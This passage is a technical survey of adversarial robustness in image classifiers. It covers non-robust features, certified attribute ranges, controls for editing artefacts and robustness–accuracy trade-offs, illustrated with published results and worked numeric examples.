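Removing weak patterns early in training raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73 without the rest of the schedule. Blur alone raised it to only 0.41, and blur with reduced colour to 0.44. This suggests that the schedule works largely by removing weak patterns. Adversarial training may work in a similar way, since a perturbation within a small radius can reverse a faint pattern but not a strong one. The schedule also raised accuracy under the strongest projected gradient descent attack tested from 11% to 39%, but that attack had a strength of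 only 0.001, so this is much weaker protection than adversarial training provides at the usual radii.

### Certified ranges for colour, texture and background

All these experiments test a limited number of altered images. Yang and colleagues instead calculate exactly where the label changes as an attribute varies, as in the gyoza example. The vision-language models they study pick the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

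The method takes two captions that differ only in the attribute, and finds the plane that contains both of their embeddings. It then rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane by an angle φ and leaves the rest alone. The lead of the current class c over a rival class c′ becomes

$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$$

where A, B and C come from the embeddings of the image and the captions. The label can change only where this lead reaches zero for some rival, and simple trigonometry gives those angles exactly.

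In an invented example, A = 0.06, B = −0.08 and C = 0.02, and the attribute reaches full strength at 60°. The lead starts at 0.08 and falls to zero at about 48°. If no other rival overtakes the class sooner, the prediction stays the same over the first 81% of the range.

Captions and images don't match perfectly, so the method also allows for an error of up to δ in the embedding. The lead must then exceed δ times the distance between the two class captions, which is 0.03 for δ = 0.05 and a distance of 0.6. The certified range then ends at about 31°, or 52% of the way.

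Yang and colleagues applied this to colour, style, texture and background on a subset of ImageNet. As δ grew, the certified ranges shrank, but the predictions inside them almost never changed under sampled errors. They also compared the calculation with real and generated image sequences in which an attribute gradually changes. For colour, the calculated share of the range with a constant prediction differed from the share along the image sequence by 6.5 to 9.6 percentage points on average for generated images, and by 0 to 21 points for real photos. A difference of zero is limited evidence that the calculation is accurate, because it can occur when the prediction never changes along the sequence.

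The certificates cover only OpenAI's standard release of CLIP, which had no adversarial training, so they provide no evidence about robust models. Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP exist, and repeating the calculation on one of them would show whether robust training lengthens the ranges for colour or texture, but not whether any extra invariance is a mistake.

### Colour remains little tested

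None of the experiments on robust networks described here recolours an object and measures how the network's output changes. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the number of colour channels in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In AlexNet, most of the increase was in the later layers. But in the first layer, Chen and colleagues noticed that edge detectors are often black and white in the robust networks and multicoloured in the standard ones. A robust network built this way could ignore colour when it finds edges and still use large areas of colour to recognise objects.

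The black-and-white images provide the best evidence from the networks' final classifications. The robust ResNet-50 classified 54% of them correctly, compared with 17% for the standard one, so colour can't have been essential for the images the robust network got right. But the edit also removed shading and fine texture, so the standard network's failures may have nothing to do with colour.

Removing an object's colour is also different from giving it the wrong colour. A network may recognise a black-and-white banana by its shape but misclassify a blue one because of its colour. The cue-conflict images test the effect of the wrong texture, and a matching test for colour would need objects in the colours of other classes.

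The saturated images come closer to this, because saturation exaggerates colour by pushing each of a pixel's three colour values towards 0 or 1. A dull red of (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) becomes almost pure red. Robust networks performed better than standard ones on these images, but again the colours changed together with the texture.

A direct test would recolour only the pixels inside an object's mask and, for comparison, make the same change to the background. It would then divide the drop in performance from each edit by the drop from removing the object. The test would need some classes that people distinguish by colour and some that they don't, since only the first kind can reveal excessive invariance. Realistic edits are hard to make. When Yang and colleagues tried a diffusion-based editor, which redraws an image to follow a written instruction, it often left visible artefacts or changed the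 identity of the object. They switched to other image generators and discarded the bad results by hand. For colour alone, shifting the hue inside a mask avoids most of these problems because it leaves the object's outline and its pattern of light and dark almost unchanged.

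## Separating semantic features from non-robust ones

Editing a photo to recolour a banana also changes the image's fine detail, usually too faintly for people to notice. A standard network may respond to those faint changes, while adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them. The robust network can therefore seem less sensitive to colour than the standard one, even if both use colour equally.

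Subtracting the effect of the faint changes may not separate semantic features from non-robust ones, because a feature could be both. Experiments on the final decisions of standard networks suggest that some features are.

### Features that a small perturbation can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. How furry an image looks could be one such feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *ρ-useful* for some ρ > 0 if

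$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

and *γ-robustly useful* for some γ > 0 if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations, and the infimum gives the worst case over that set. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is negative, so it then points to the wrong class.

For a linear feature f(x) = w·x + b, the worst perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖. For example, if two hypothetical features are both 0.6-useful and ε is 0.5, an attack reduces the usefulness of a feature with ‖w‖ = 0.2 to 0.5, and that of a feature with ‖w‖ = 4 to −1.4.

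Neither definition refers to what people see. If all three colour values of every pixel in a 15×15-pixel object change by 0.1, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.6, which is within the radius of 3 common for robust ImageNet networks. If a difference in shade that small separates two classes, it is a non-robust feature of an object that size, even when people can see it.

### Two rebuilt training sets

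To test whether robustness depends on the data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They rebuilt the whole training set with the activation-matching search described earlier:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image until its activations in the robust network's penultimate layer are close to those of x.
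4. Give the result the label of x.

The starting image is unrelated to the label of x, so whatever remains of it should not help predict that label. The "non-robust" training set is made the same way, but with a standard network in step 1, and its images tend to look like their starting images. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images.

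| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust set, standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images don't simply encode the original network's settings.

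### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images on their own. They perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a different class, then used that class as its new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example. They chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as relabelling every dog as "cat".

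| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on ordinary test images with their correct labels. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible object would call every dog in the test set a cat. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the faint perturbations that holds for real photographs.

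The random version is weaker evidence because faint traces of robust features in the perturbations could explain an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of the 88% achieved (Goh, 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*). The fixed rule guards against this, since under that rule the robust features point to the wrong class.

Some adversarial examples work without changing a useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that don't fool other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from training on them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have causes other than useful patterns. Part of a standard network's response to fine grain may therefore be a quirk of that network, and removing it would lose no useful information.

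*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the definitions also allow a useful, non-robust feature to be a mixture of a robust pattern and noise. Suppose a feature equals 0.8a + 0.6n, where a is a robust pattern with a usefulness of 0.5 and n is noise unrelated to the label. Its usefulness is 0.4, all of it from a. A perturbation that pushes n by 2 in the wrong direction lowers this to −0.8, so the feature is non-robust even though its useful part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such mixtures can't explain their relabelling results, because a network that had learned only from changes in n would fail on ordinary images.

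### What the robust set can't reveal

The robust set can't show whether adversarial training discards semantic features, because its images are built from the robust network's representation. Ilyas and colleagues want every feature this network uses to stay as useful as before, and every other feature to become useless. They note that they can't check those other features directly because they have no access to them.

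The procedure can remove a semantic feature in the same way it removes faint noise. Suppose the robust network no longer responds to how yellow a banana is. Matching the original's colour then doesn't help the search, so the rebuilt image may keep the colour of the random starting image. Colour no longer predicts the label in the rebuilt set, so a new network trained on that set won't learn to use it.

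The fall in clean accuracy from 95.25% to 85.40% is equally ambiguous, because the missing information could be visible attributes, faint patterns or both, and some of the loss may come from imperfect reconstruction. People could help separate these causes by judging single attributes, such as a fruit's ripeness, in the rebuilt images. But in the surveys by Nanda and colleagues, people only matched whole photos.

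A simplified theory in the same paper shows how robust training can discard useful information regardless of its meaning. It assumes two classes with normally distributed images, opposite means μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier answers with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so when the directions vary independently, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, robust training leaves the means alone and replaces Σ with

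$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ shrinks as the radius grows.

As an invented example, suppose λ is 10. One direction has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and a second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both means are one standard deviation from zero, so the directions are equally informative. Before robust training, a change of one standard deviation in either direction moves the classifier's score by 1. After robust training, the same change moves the score by 0.95 in the first direction and 0.07 in the second.

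The formula depends only on the size of the variation. If the narrow direction were the difference in shade between ripe and unripe fruit, robust training would suppress it just as strongly as it would a meaningless pattern.

### Small patterns inside recognisable ones

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked what non-robust features respond to. These features might be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the object, or small parts of recognisable patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such parts look like noise when a perturbation adds them on their own, and Springer and colleagues call them *entangled* with robust features.

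They combined the two constructions by Ilyas and colleagues in one test. They trained networks on relabelled images, from which they should learn only non-robust features, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's representation, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were independent, accuracy should be no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

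The last four columns show accuracy on test images rebuilt from robust networks with different ℓ2 radii:

| Network | Original test images | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Robust, radius 1/2 | 86.5% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Random new labels | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| New labels by a fixed rule | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

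The network trained on random labels scores more than twice the chance level. Leaked robust features could explain some of that. In the fixed-rule network, however, they should push accuracy below 10%, and the network still scores 11% to 14%. The paper's text says this network fails to beat chance at large radii, but its table shows otherwise. On ImageNet-9, a small-image version of the nine-animal dataset, the fixed-rule network scores 22% to 24%, against a stated chance level of 11.1%. The evidence for some overlap is fairly good, but the CIFAR-10 margin is small.

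The columns for larger radii matter most. At a radius of 1/16, the rebuilt images still look much like their random starting images, so a standard network's 79.9% doesn't come from objects that people would recognise. The robust network's 18.2% on the same images isn't evidence of excessive invariance, since people would probably reject those labels too.

If semantic and non-robust features are entangled, removing the non-robust ones would also remove part of the semantic ones. For example, a network that stops responding to the fine texture of noses has lost one way to recognise a dog, though it may still recognise the nose by its shape. However, Springer and colleagues demonstrated the overlap in networks without adversarial training, and they didn't measure how much recognisable content a robust network loses.

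As the radius grows from 1/16 to 1, the standard network's accuracy on the rebuilt images falls from 79.9% to 56.3%. Springer and colleagues suggest that robust networks begin to ignore useful features, including some that survive smaller perturbations. Elsewhere, they suggest that the images progressively lose dataset artefacts. The accuracies fit both explanations, but only the first raises the possibility that robust networks ignore semantic features.

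### Shortcuts, or mixtures of many features?

Later work disagrees about whether non-robust features carry real information about objects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes the relabelling results as proof that they do, even if people can't recognise them. It also describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most images, so people can see at least some of what misleads networks.

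Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help with any way of learning, not only learning from labels. They therefore trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with methods that use no labels, such as restoring noisy images or matching two altered copies of a picture. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images. On Tiny ImageNet, the results included:

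| Training method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Matching altered copies | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Restoring noisy images | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features were nearly useless for learning without labels, so Li and colleagues call them shortcuts specific to one way of learning. On that view, a robust network that ignores them loses little of value.

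The result doesn't refute entanglement. The non-robust set contains only what one standard network learned from labels, and Springer and colleagues argue that different networks can use different small parts of the same object. A network that learns without labels may use other parts. The printed non-robust examples also start from random noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that starting from noise instead of photos lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.68% to 45.60%, perhaps because the images were too unlike real ones. If the whole non-robust set started from noise, this could explain some of its poor performance.

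Li and colleagues also report that networks trained on the robust set are largely not robust under AutoAttack. This weakens the case for entanglement more directly, because the rebuilt images may still contain non-robust patterns. If so, networks trained on the relabelled images could beat chance on the rebuilt images without any overlap between the two kinds of feature.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 40 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises "dog" by 40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2, although no single change matters much. The perturbation looks like noise because it combines many unrelated features.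 On this account, a network can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations combine individually useful patterns.

In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced superposition, cutting the average overlap between features by about half. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s. These autoencoders try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and they did this better on more robust networks, as the theory predicts.

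If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network can represent fewer features than a standard one of the same size. Some of the lost features could be semantic, even if they had no special connection with the faint patterns in an attack. The experiments don't identify which features are lost.

### What an edit changes besides the attribute

In an attribute test, the edited image differs from the original by the intended change plus a trace left by the editing tool. If the two effects simply add up, the difference between the networks has two parts:

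$$D_{\text{std}}-D_{\text{rob}}=(c_{\text{std}}-c_{\text{rob}})+(t_{\text{std}}-t_{\text{rob}})$$

The measured drop in a network's score, D, has a part c due to colour and a part t due to the trace. A robust network's t is likely to be near zero, so the standard network's D can be larger even when c is the same for both. The normalised measure described earlier doesn't remove t.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) faced a visible version of this problem in *ImageNet-E*, which tests changes in background, size, position and direction. Earlier background tests cut out an object and pasted it onto another scene, leaving obvious artefacts. *ImageNet-E* instead blends object and background with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. For resized objects, blending lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far a set of images departs from real ones, from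 50.64 with pasting to 32.59. But a diffusion model redraws the image, so these more natural-looking results may still contain faint traces of the editing.

Making backgrounds more complex lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23% across the networks tested. Some of the networks trained for robustness, which included adversarially trained ones, did worse than standard networks on these edits. Insensitivity to traces left by the editing can't explain this result, because it would have improved their scores.

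### Controls for editing traces

Four controls can help to separate an attribute's effect from the editor's trace. Each leaves something open.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with the same norm as the edit | The network responds to any change of that size | Structured traces, which random noise doesn't resemble |
| Recolouring the object, then restoring its colour | The trace alone causes the drop | Traces that restoring the colour also undoes |
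| Compressing or blurring the images | The response depends on fine grain | Broad traces, and meaningful detail that the filter removes |
| Repeating the edit with several tools | The response depends on one tool | Traces that all the tools share |

Matching the noise control to the norm of the whole edit could make the noise too strong. Changing every colour value of a 10,000-pixel object by 0.3 gives an edit with an ℓ2 norm of about 52. Random noise of that norm, confined to the object, also changes each value by about 0.3, but could hide the object under heavy speckle. A fairer control for the trace would first separate the fine part of the edit from the broad change in colour, then match the noise to the norm of the fine part only.

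Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, show how filtering works in practice. They studied how edits to features such as age, pose and lighting affect face-recognition networks, which decide whether two photos show the same person. Their attack, BoundStyle, adjusts the code that an image generator turns into a face. An earlier attack, DiffPrivate, uses a diffusion model.

BoundStyle and DiffPrivate edited the images without any filter in place. JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters were then applied before recognition. The filters restored at most 6 percentage points of accuracy against BoundStyle, but up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. Much of DiffPrivate's success therefore depended on faint pixel changes added alongside the visible edit.

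Two other checks were consistent with this. More than 90% of the energy in BoundStyle's changes lay within a frequency radius of about 15, compared with about 30 for DiffPrivate. Adding pixel perturbations to a defence that already trained on BoundStyle edits raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about 1 point either way.

Even so, passing the filter test doesn't show that a network was wrong to change its answer. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to compare the faces. The participants were right on about 85% of unedited pairs, but on only 64.8% of pairs with the weakest BoundStyle edit and 33.2% with the strongest. Many of the stronger edits apparently made people see a different person.

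For object recognition, the filter must also be mild, because filtering as heavily as Zhang and Zhu did would leave a standard network with too little accuracy for a useful comparison. The unedited image should get the same filter, so that the filter's effect isn't mistaken for the edit's.

### Recolouring a banana and changing it back

The restoring control is easiest to follow with numbers. These are invented probabilities for "banana":

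| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recoloured blue | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Recoloured blue, then yellow again | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Drop after recolouring | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Drop that remains after restoring | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Difference, attributed to colour | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The standard network seems almost four times as sensitive to colour as the robust one before the control, and less than twice as sensitive after it. If removing the banana lowers the standard network's probability by 0.85 and the robust network's by 0.50, the normalised effects of colour are 0.21 and 0.20, so the robust network's apparent colour-blindness almost disappears.

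This correction may be too large, because the restored image was edited twice. If a single edit leaves only half the trace, the standard network's colour effect is 0.29 rather than 0.18, or 0.34 after normalisation, while the robust network's stays near 0.21. Repainting the banana in its own colour takes only one edit and would narrow this range. The restored banana's shade also needs checking against the original, since any leftover tint would count as a trace.

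Subtraction works less well when a test counts only changed answers. Suppose "banana" leads the next class by 3.5 logits, the blue colour reduces that lead by 3 and the trace reduces it by 1. Only the two together change the answer. In the control, the restored image is still labelled "banana", so the trace seems to have played no part, even though the blue image would also have been labelled "banana" without it. Comparing the lead in logits avoids this problem.

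All four controls are limited because semantic features can be entangled with non-robust ones. The brown spots on a ripe banana, for example, are fine detail but also evidence of ripeness. Blurring removes them, and recolouring can change their contrast with the peel. A standard network that responds to the spots is using a semantic feature, but the filter control would count its response as sensitivity to noise. To tell the two apart, people would have to grade the bananas' ripeness with and without the fine detail.

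## What invariance costs in accuracy

If adversarial training makes a network ignore the brown spots on a banana, a program that grades ripeness will get some ordinary photos wrong, which lowers its clean accuracy. It will also make mistakes on images that someone has edited until the true label changed, but ordinary testing doesn't reveal these mistakes because standard test sets contain no such images. Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on the background, which lowers accuracy when objects appear in unfamiliar places. The experiments below measure all three kinds of error in the networks' final predictions.

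### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Their example has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

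With p = 0.95, the strong feature x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.04, for example, each weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero and its sign is almost never wrong. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

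An ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 2η, or 0.08, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.04 on the correct side to 0.04 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 can't reverse its sign.

We can find how much robust accuracy remains possible by counting the examples whose strong feature indicates one label and whose weak features indicate the other.

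- In ordinary data, 5% of examples are conflicts, and the weak features are right in all of them.
- Under the attack, 95% of examples are conflicts, and the strong feature is right in all of them.

The classifier can't tell an attacked conflict from an ordinary one. If its clean error is 1%, it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of ordinary conflicts, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. It then sides with the strong feature in a fifth of the attacked conflicts too, which gives a robust accuracy of 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Answering against both kinds of feature when they agree would not help, because it would cost far more clean accuracy than it gained under attack. In general, a classifier with a clean error of at most δ satisfies

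$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A clean error of 4% raises the limit to 76%, and an error of 5% raises it to 95%, which a classifier can reach by using x₁ alone. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarially training a common kind of linear classifier produces this solution, which gives the weak features no weight and scores 95% with or without an attack. With ordinary training, the classifier scores above 99% on clean data and below 1% under attack.

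More data can't remove this trade-off, because the proof applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The proof does require the strong feature to be imperfect, because if p were 1, a classifier using that feature alone would be both accurate and robust.

The proof also doesn't depend on what the weak features are. The loss in accuracy would be the same whether they were grain that nobody can see or the spots on a banana. Lower clean accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a robust network ignores features people use.

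Tsipras and colleagues found a similar cutoff on real digits when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 for the robust one. Theory suggests that a pixel helps against an attack only if its average correlation with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, is at least about as large as the radius. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold. Some of the ignored pixels could matter to people. For example, the crossbar that some writers draw through a 7 is easy to see, but its pixels correlate only weakly with the label because most 7s lack it.

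### How much clean accuracy real networks lose

On CIFAR-10, the standard network that Tsipras and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training lowered this more as the radius grew:

| ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
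| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Invariance to small perturbations doesn't always reduce accuracy. An MNIST network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 99.41%, slightly above the standard network's 99.31%.

When Tsipras and colleagues used only a few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the standard network improved faster and overtook the robust one. These results contradict the simplest form of the objection that the accuracy losses come from too little data or poor training methods.

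With much more training data, the gap in clean accuracy is smaller. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. At a radius of 8/255, it reached a clean accuracy of 93.68% and the robust accuracy of 73.71% mentioned earlier. Its clean accuracy is 14 points above that of the older robust network and slightly above that of the older standard one. Standard networks have also improved, to nearly 100%, so a gap of about 6 points remains, down from about 13. Robust training plausibly needs far more data to reach its limit, so the standard network benefits first.

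Accuracy also depends on the training method. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. They used the same amount of computation as the previous record holder to train a network less than a third the size on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point above the previous record, and 93.11% clean accuracy.

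Other changes to the training method raise one kind of accuracy but lower the other. Tsipras and colleagues trained on equal parts ordinary and perturbed images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

The loss was larger on ImageNet. The robust ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues studied in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 57.90%, compared with 76.13% for a standard ResNet-50. Progress on CIFAR-10 since then suggests that part of this 18-point gap was also due to the data and methods available at the time.

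A deeper objection is that photographs needn't involve any trade-off. If images of different classes are always more than twice the radius apart, the regions around them that a robust network must label consistently don't overlap, so some classifier labels every image correctly and robustly. Two unrelated photos almost always differ in at least one pixel by far more than 16/255, which is twice a radius of 8/255. The toy task lacks this separation, because its attack turns an example of one class into a typical example of the other.

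However, training may not find such a classifier, even if one exists. Tsipras and colleagues similarly concede that even when a dataset allows a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when adversarial training removes them. When classes are far apart, a network can also be robust at radii where it should not be, and this won't show up on the test set.

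### A 95% score from the wrong feature

Tramèr and colleagues adapted the toy task to show how a network can ignore what defines a class and still score well. Each example has a hidden value z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1+1/k}{2}\\ -z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1-1/k}{2}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

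The oracle's label depends only on the sign of x₁, and k sets how closely the other features follow z. k is large for the set of all images that people could label. With k = 100, x₂ matches the true label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

Dataset makers leave out unusual images. The toy model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the true label 95.5% of the time and becomes an overly-robust feature.

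Now take a classifier that answers with the sign of x₂ and ignores everything else. This is what happens to an example with z = +1 and x₂ = 1:

| Change | x₁ | x₂ | True label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lower x₂ by 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | +1 | +1 |
| Lower x₁ by 0.6 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

No perturbation of size 0.99 can reverse x₂, so the classifier has a robust accuracy of about 95% at that radius. But any perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse x₁ and therefore the true label. If the oracle relabels the perturbed examples, an attacker can reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0%. (The model also assumes that a few labels in the dataset are wrong, which the proof of the 95% figure overlooks. With 1% wrong labels, the score would be 94.5%.)

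The radius determines which feature robust training rewards. At a radius of 0.4, an attack can't reverse x₁, so the best strategy is to use x₁, the feature that defines the class. At 0.99, an attack can always reverse x₁, and only x₂ still predicts the dataset's labels.

Ordinary training has the opposite problem in this task. The most accurate classifier gives some weight to the many weak features, so changing each by an amount on the order of 1/√d can reverse its prediction without changing the true label.

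Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a real counterpart to x₂ in MNIST. This count predicts the class 8 fairly well among MNIST digits and is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4, though it is probably a poor way to tell whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8.

### Why ordinary test digits miss the failure

Test images come from the same collection as the training images, so an overly robust feature works equally well on both. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so even an infinite supply of them might never include the edited digits that people relabelled.

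Accuracy on MNIST may not reveal excessive invariance because the images are so far apart. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, any two different images are exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a network can keep its label constant within 0.4 of every training image without contradicting another label. Such a network would misclassify a 1 that faint grey strokes had turned into a 4, but MNIST contains no images like that to test it on.

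This explains how a network can fit the training labels at too large a radius, but not how it succeeds on new digits. The certified network described earlier provably keeps the original label under all perturbations of up to 0.4 for at least 87% of test digits. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that MNIST must contain features that predict the label even under perturbations large enough to change it. Using those features raises a network's robust accuracy because perturbed images are scored against their original labels.

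### Rotating and shifting digits during training

If a feature predicts the label only because the dataset lacks variety, adding variety to the training images should make the feature less predictive. In the toy task, randomising every feature except x₁ would force the classifier to use x₁.

Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers against an attacker that first rotates and shifts each digit slightly and then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation. For every training digit, they sampled ten combinations of rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent on each, and trained on the most damaging result. They repeated this for ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. At 0.25 and above, training converged only if they started with a network trained at 0.2 and raised the radius gradually.

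Networks trained with rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often than networks trained without them on the edits of size 0.4 that had changed people's answers. They still did worse than the undefended network at large radii. Robust accuracy also became harder to achieve as the radius grew, as one would expect if the rotated and shifted digits had removed some overly-robust features.

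In this experiment, a network may switch to new labels more often simply because it has become less robust, so a fair test would compare networks with equal robust accuracy. The attacker also imitates the method that produced the test edits, which starts from rotated and shifted training digits, so the gain might be smaller on edits drawn by hand.

### Training on edited digits with their new labels

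A more direct repair is to train the network on class-changing edits, using the labels that people give them. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, by Rauter and colleagues, tests this on MNIST. They generated 500 edited digits with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each digit as its training label.

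The researchers compared retraining on the edited digits alone with joint training, which mixes those digits into every round of adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They also compared people's labels with the algorithm's. The human agreement scores cover the same 100 hand-made edits as before.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
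| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then edits with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then edits with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then edits with people's labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then edits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Joint, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

With the algorithm's labels, the standard network's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, and the adversarially trained network lost most of its robustness. Many automated edits don't change the digit people see, so an algorithm that labels the edited images without human input will often be wrong.

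Retraining on edits alone also worked poorly with people's labels. The standard network did not improve, and the adversarially trained one gained 9 points of human agreement but lost 37 points of robust accuracy. This retraining used no freshly perturbed digits, so nothing preserved the network's earlier robustness.

Joint training gave the best balance. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised human agreement by 13 points and lowered robust accuracy by 10 points, while clean accuracy was almost the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on what kind of altered images a user expects. Rauter and colleagues calculate that joint training is the best choice if class-changing edits make up between 43% and 90% of altered images. Adversarial training alone does better below that range, and standard training does better above it.

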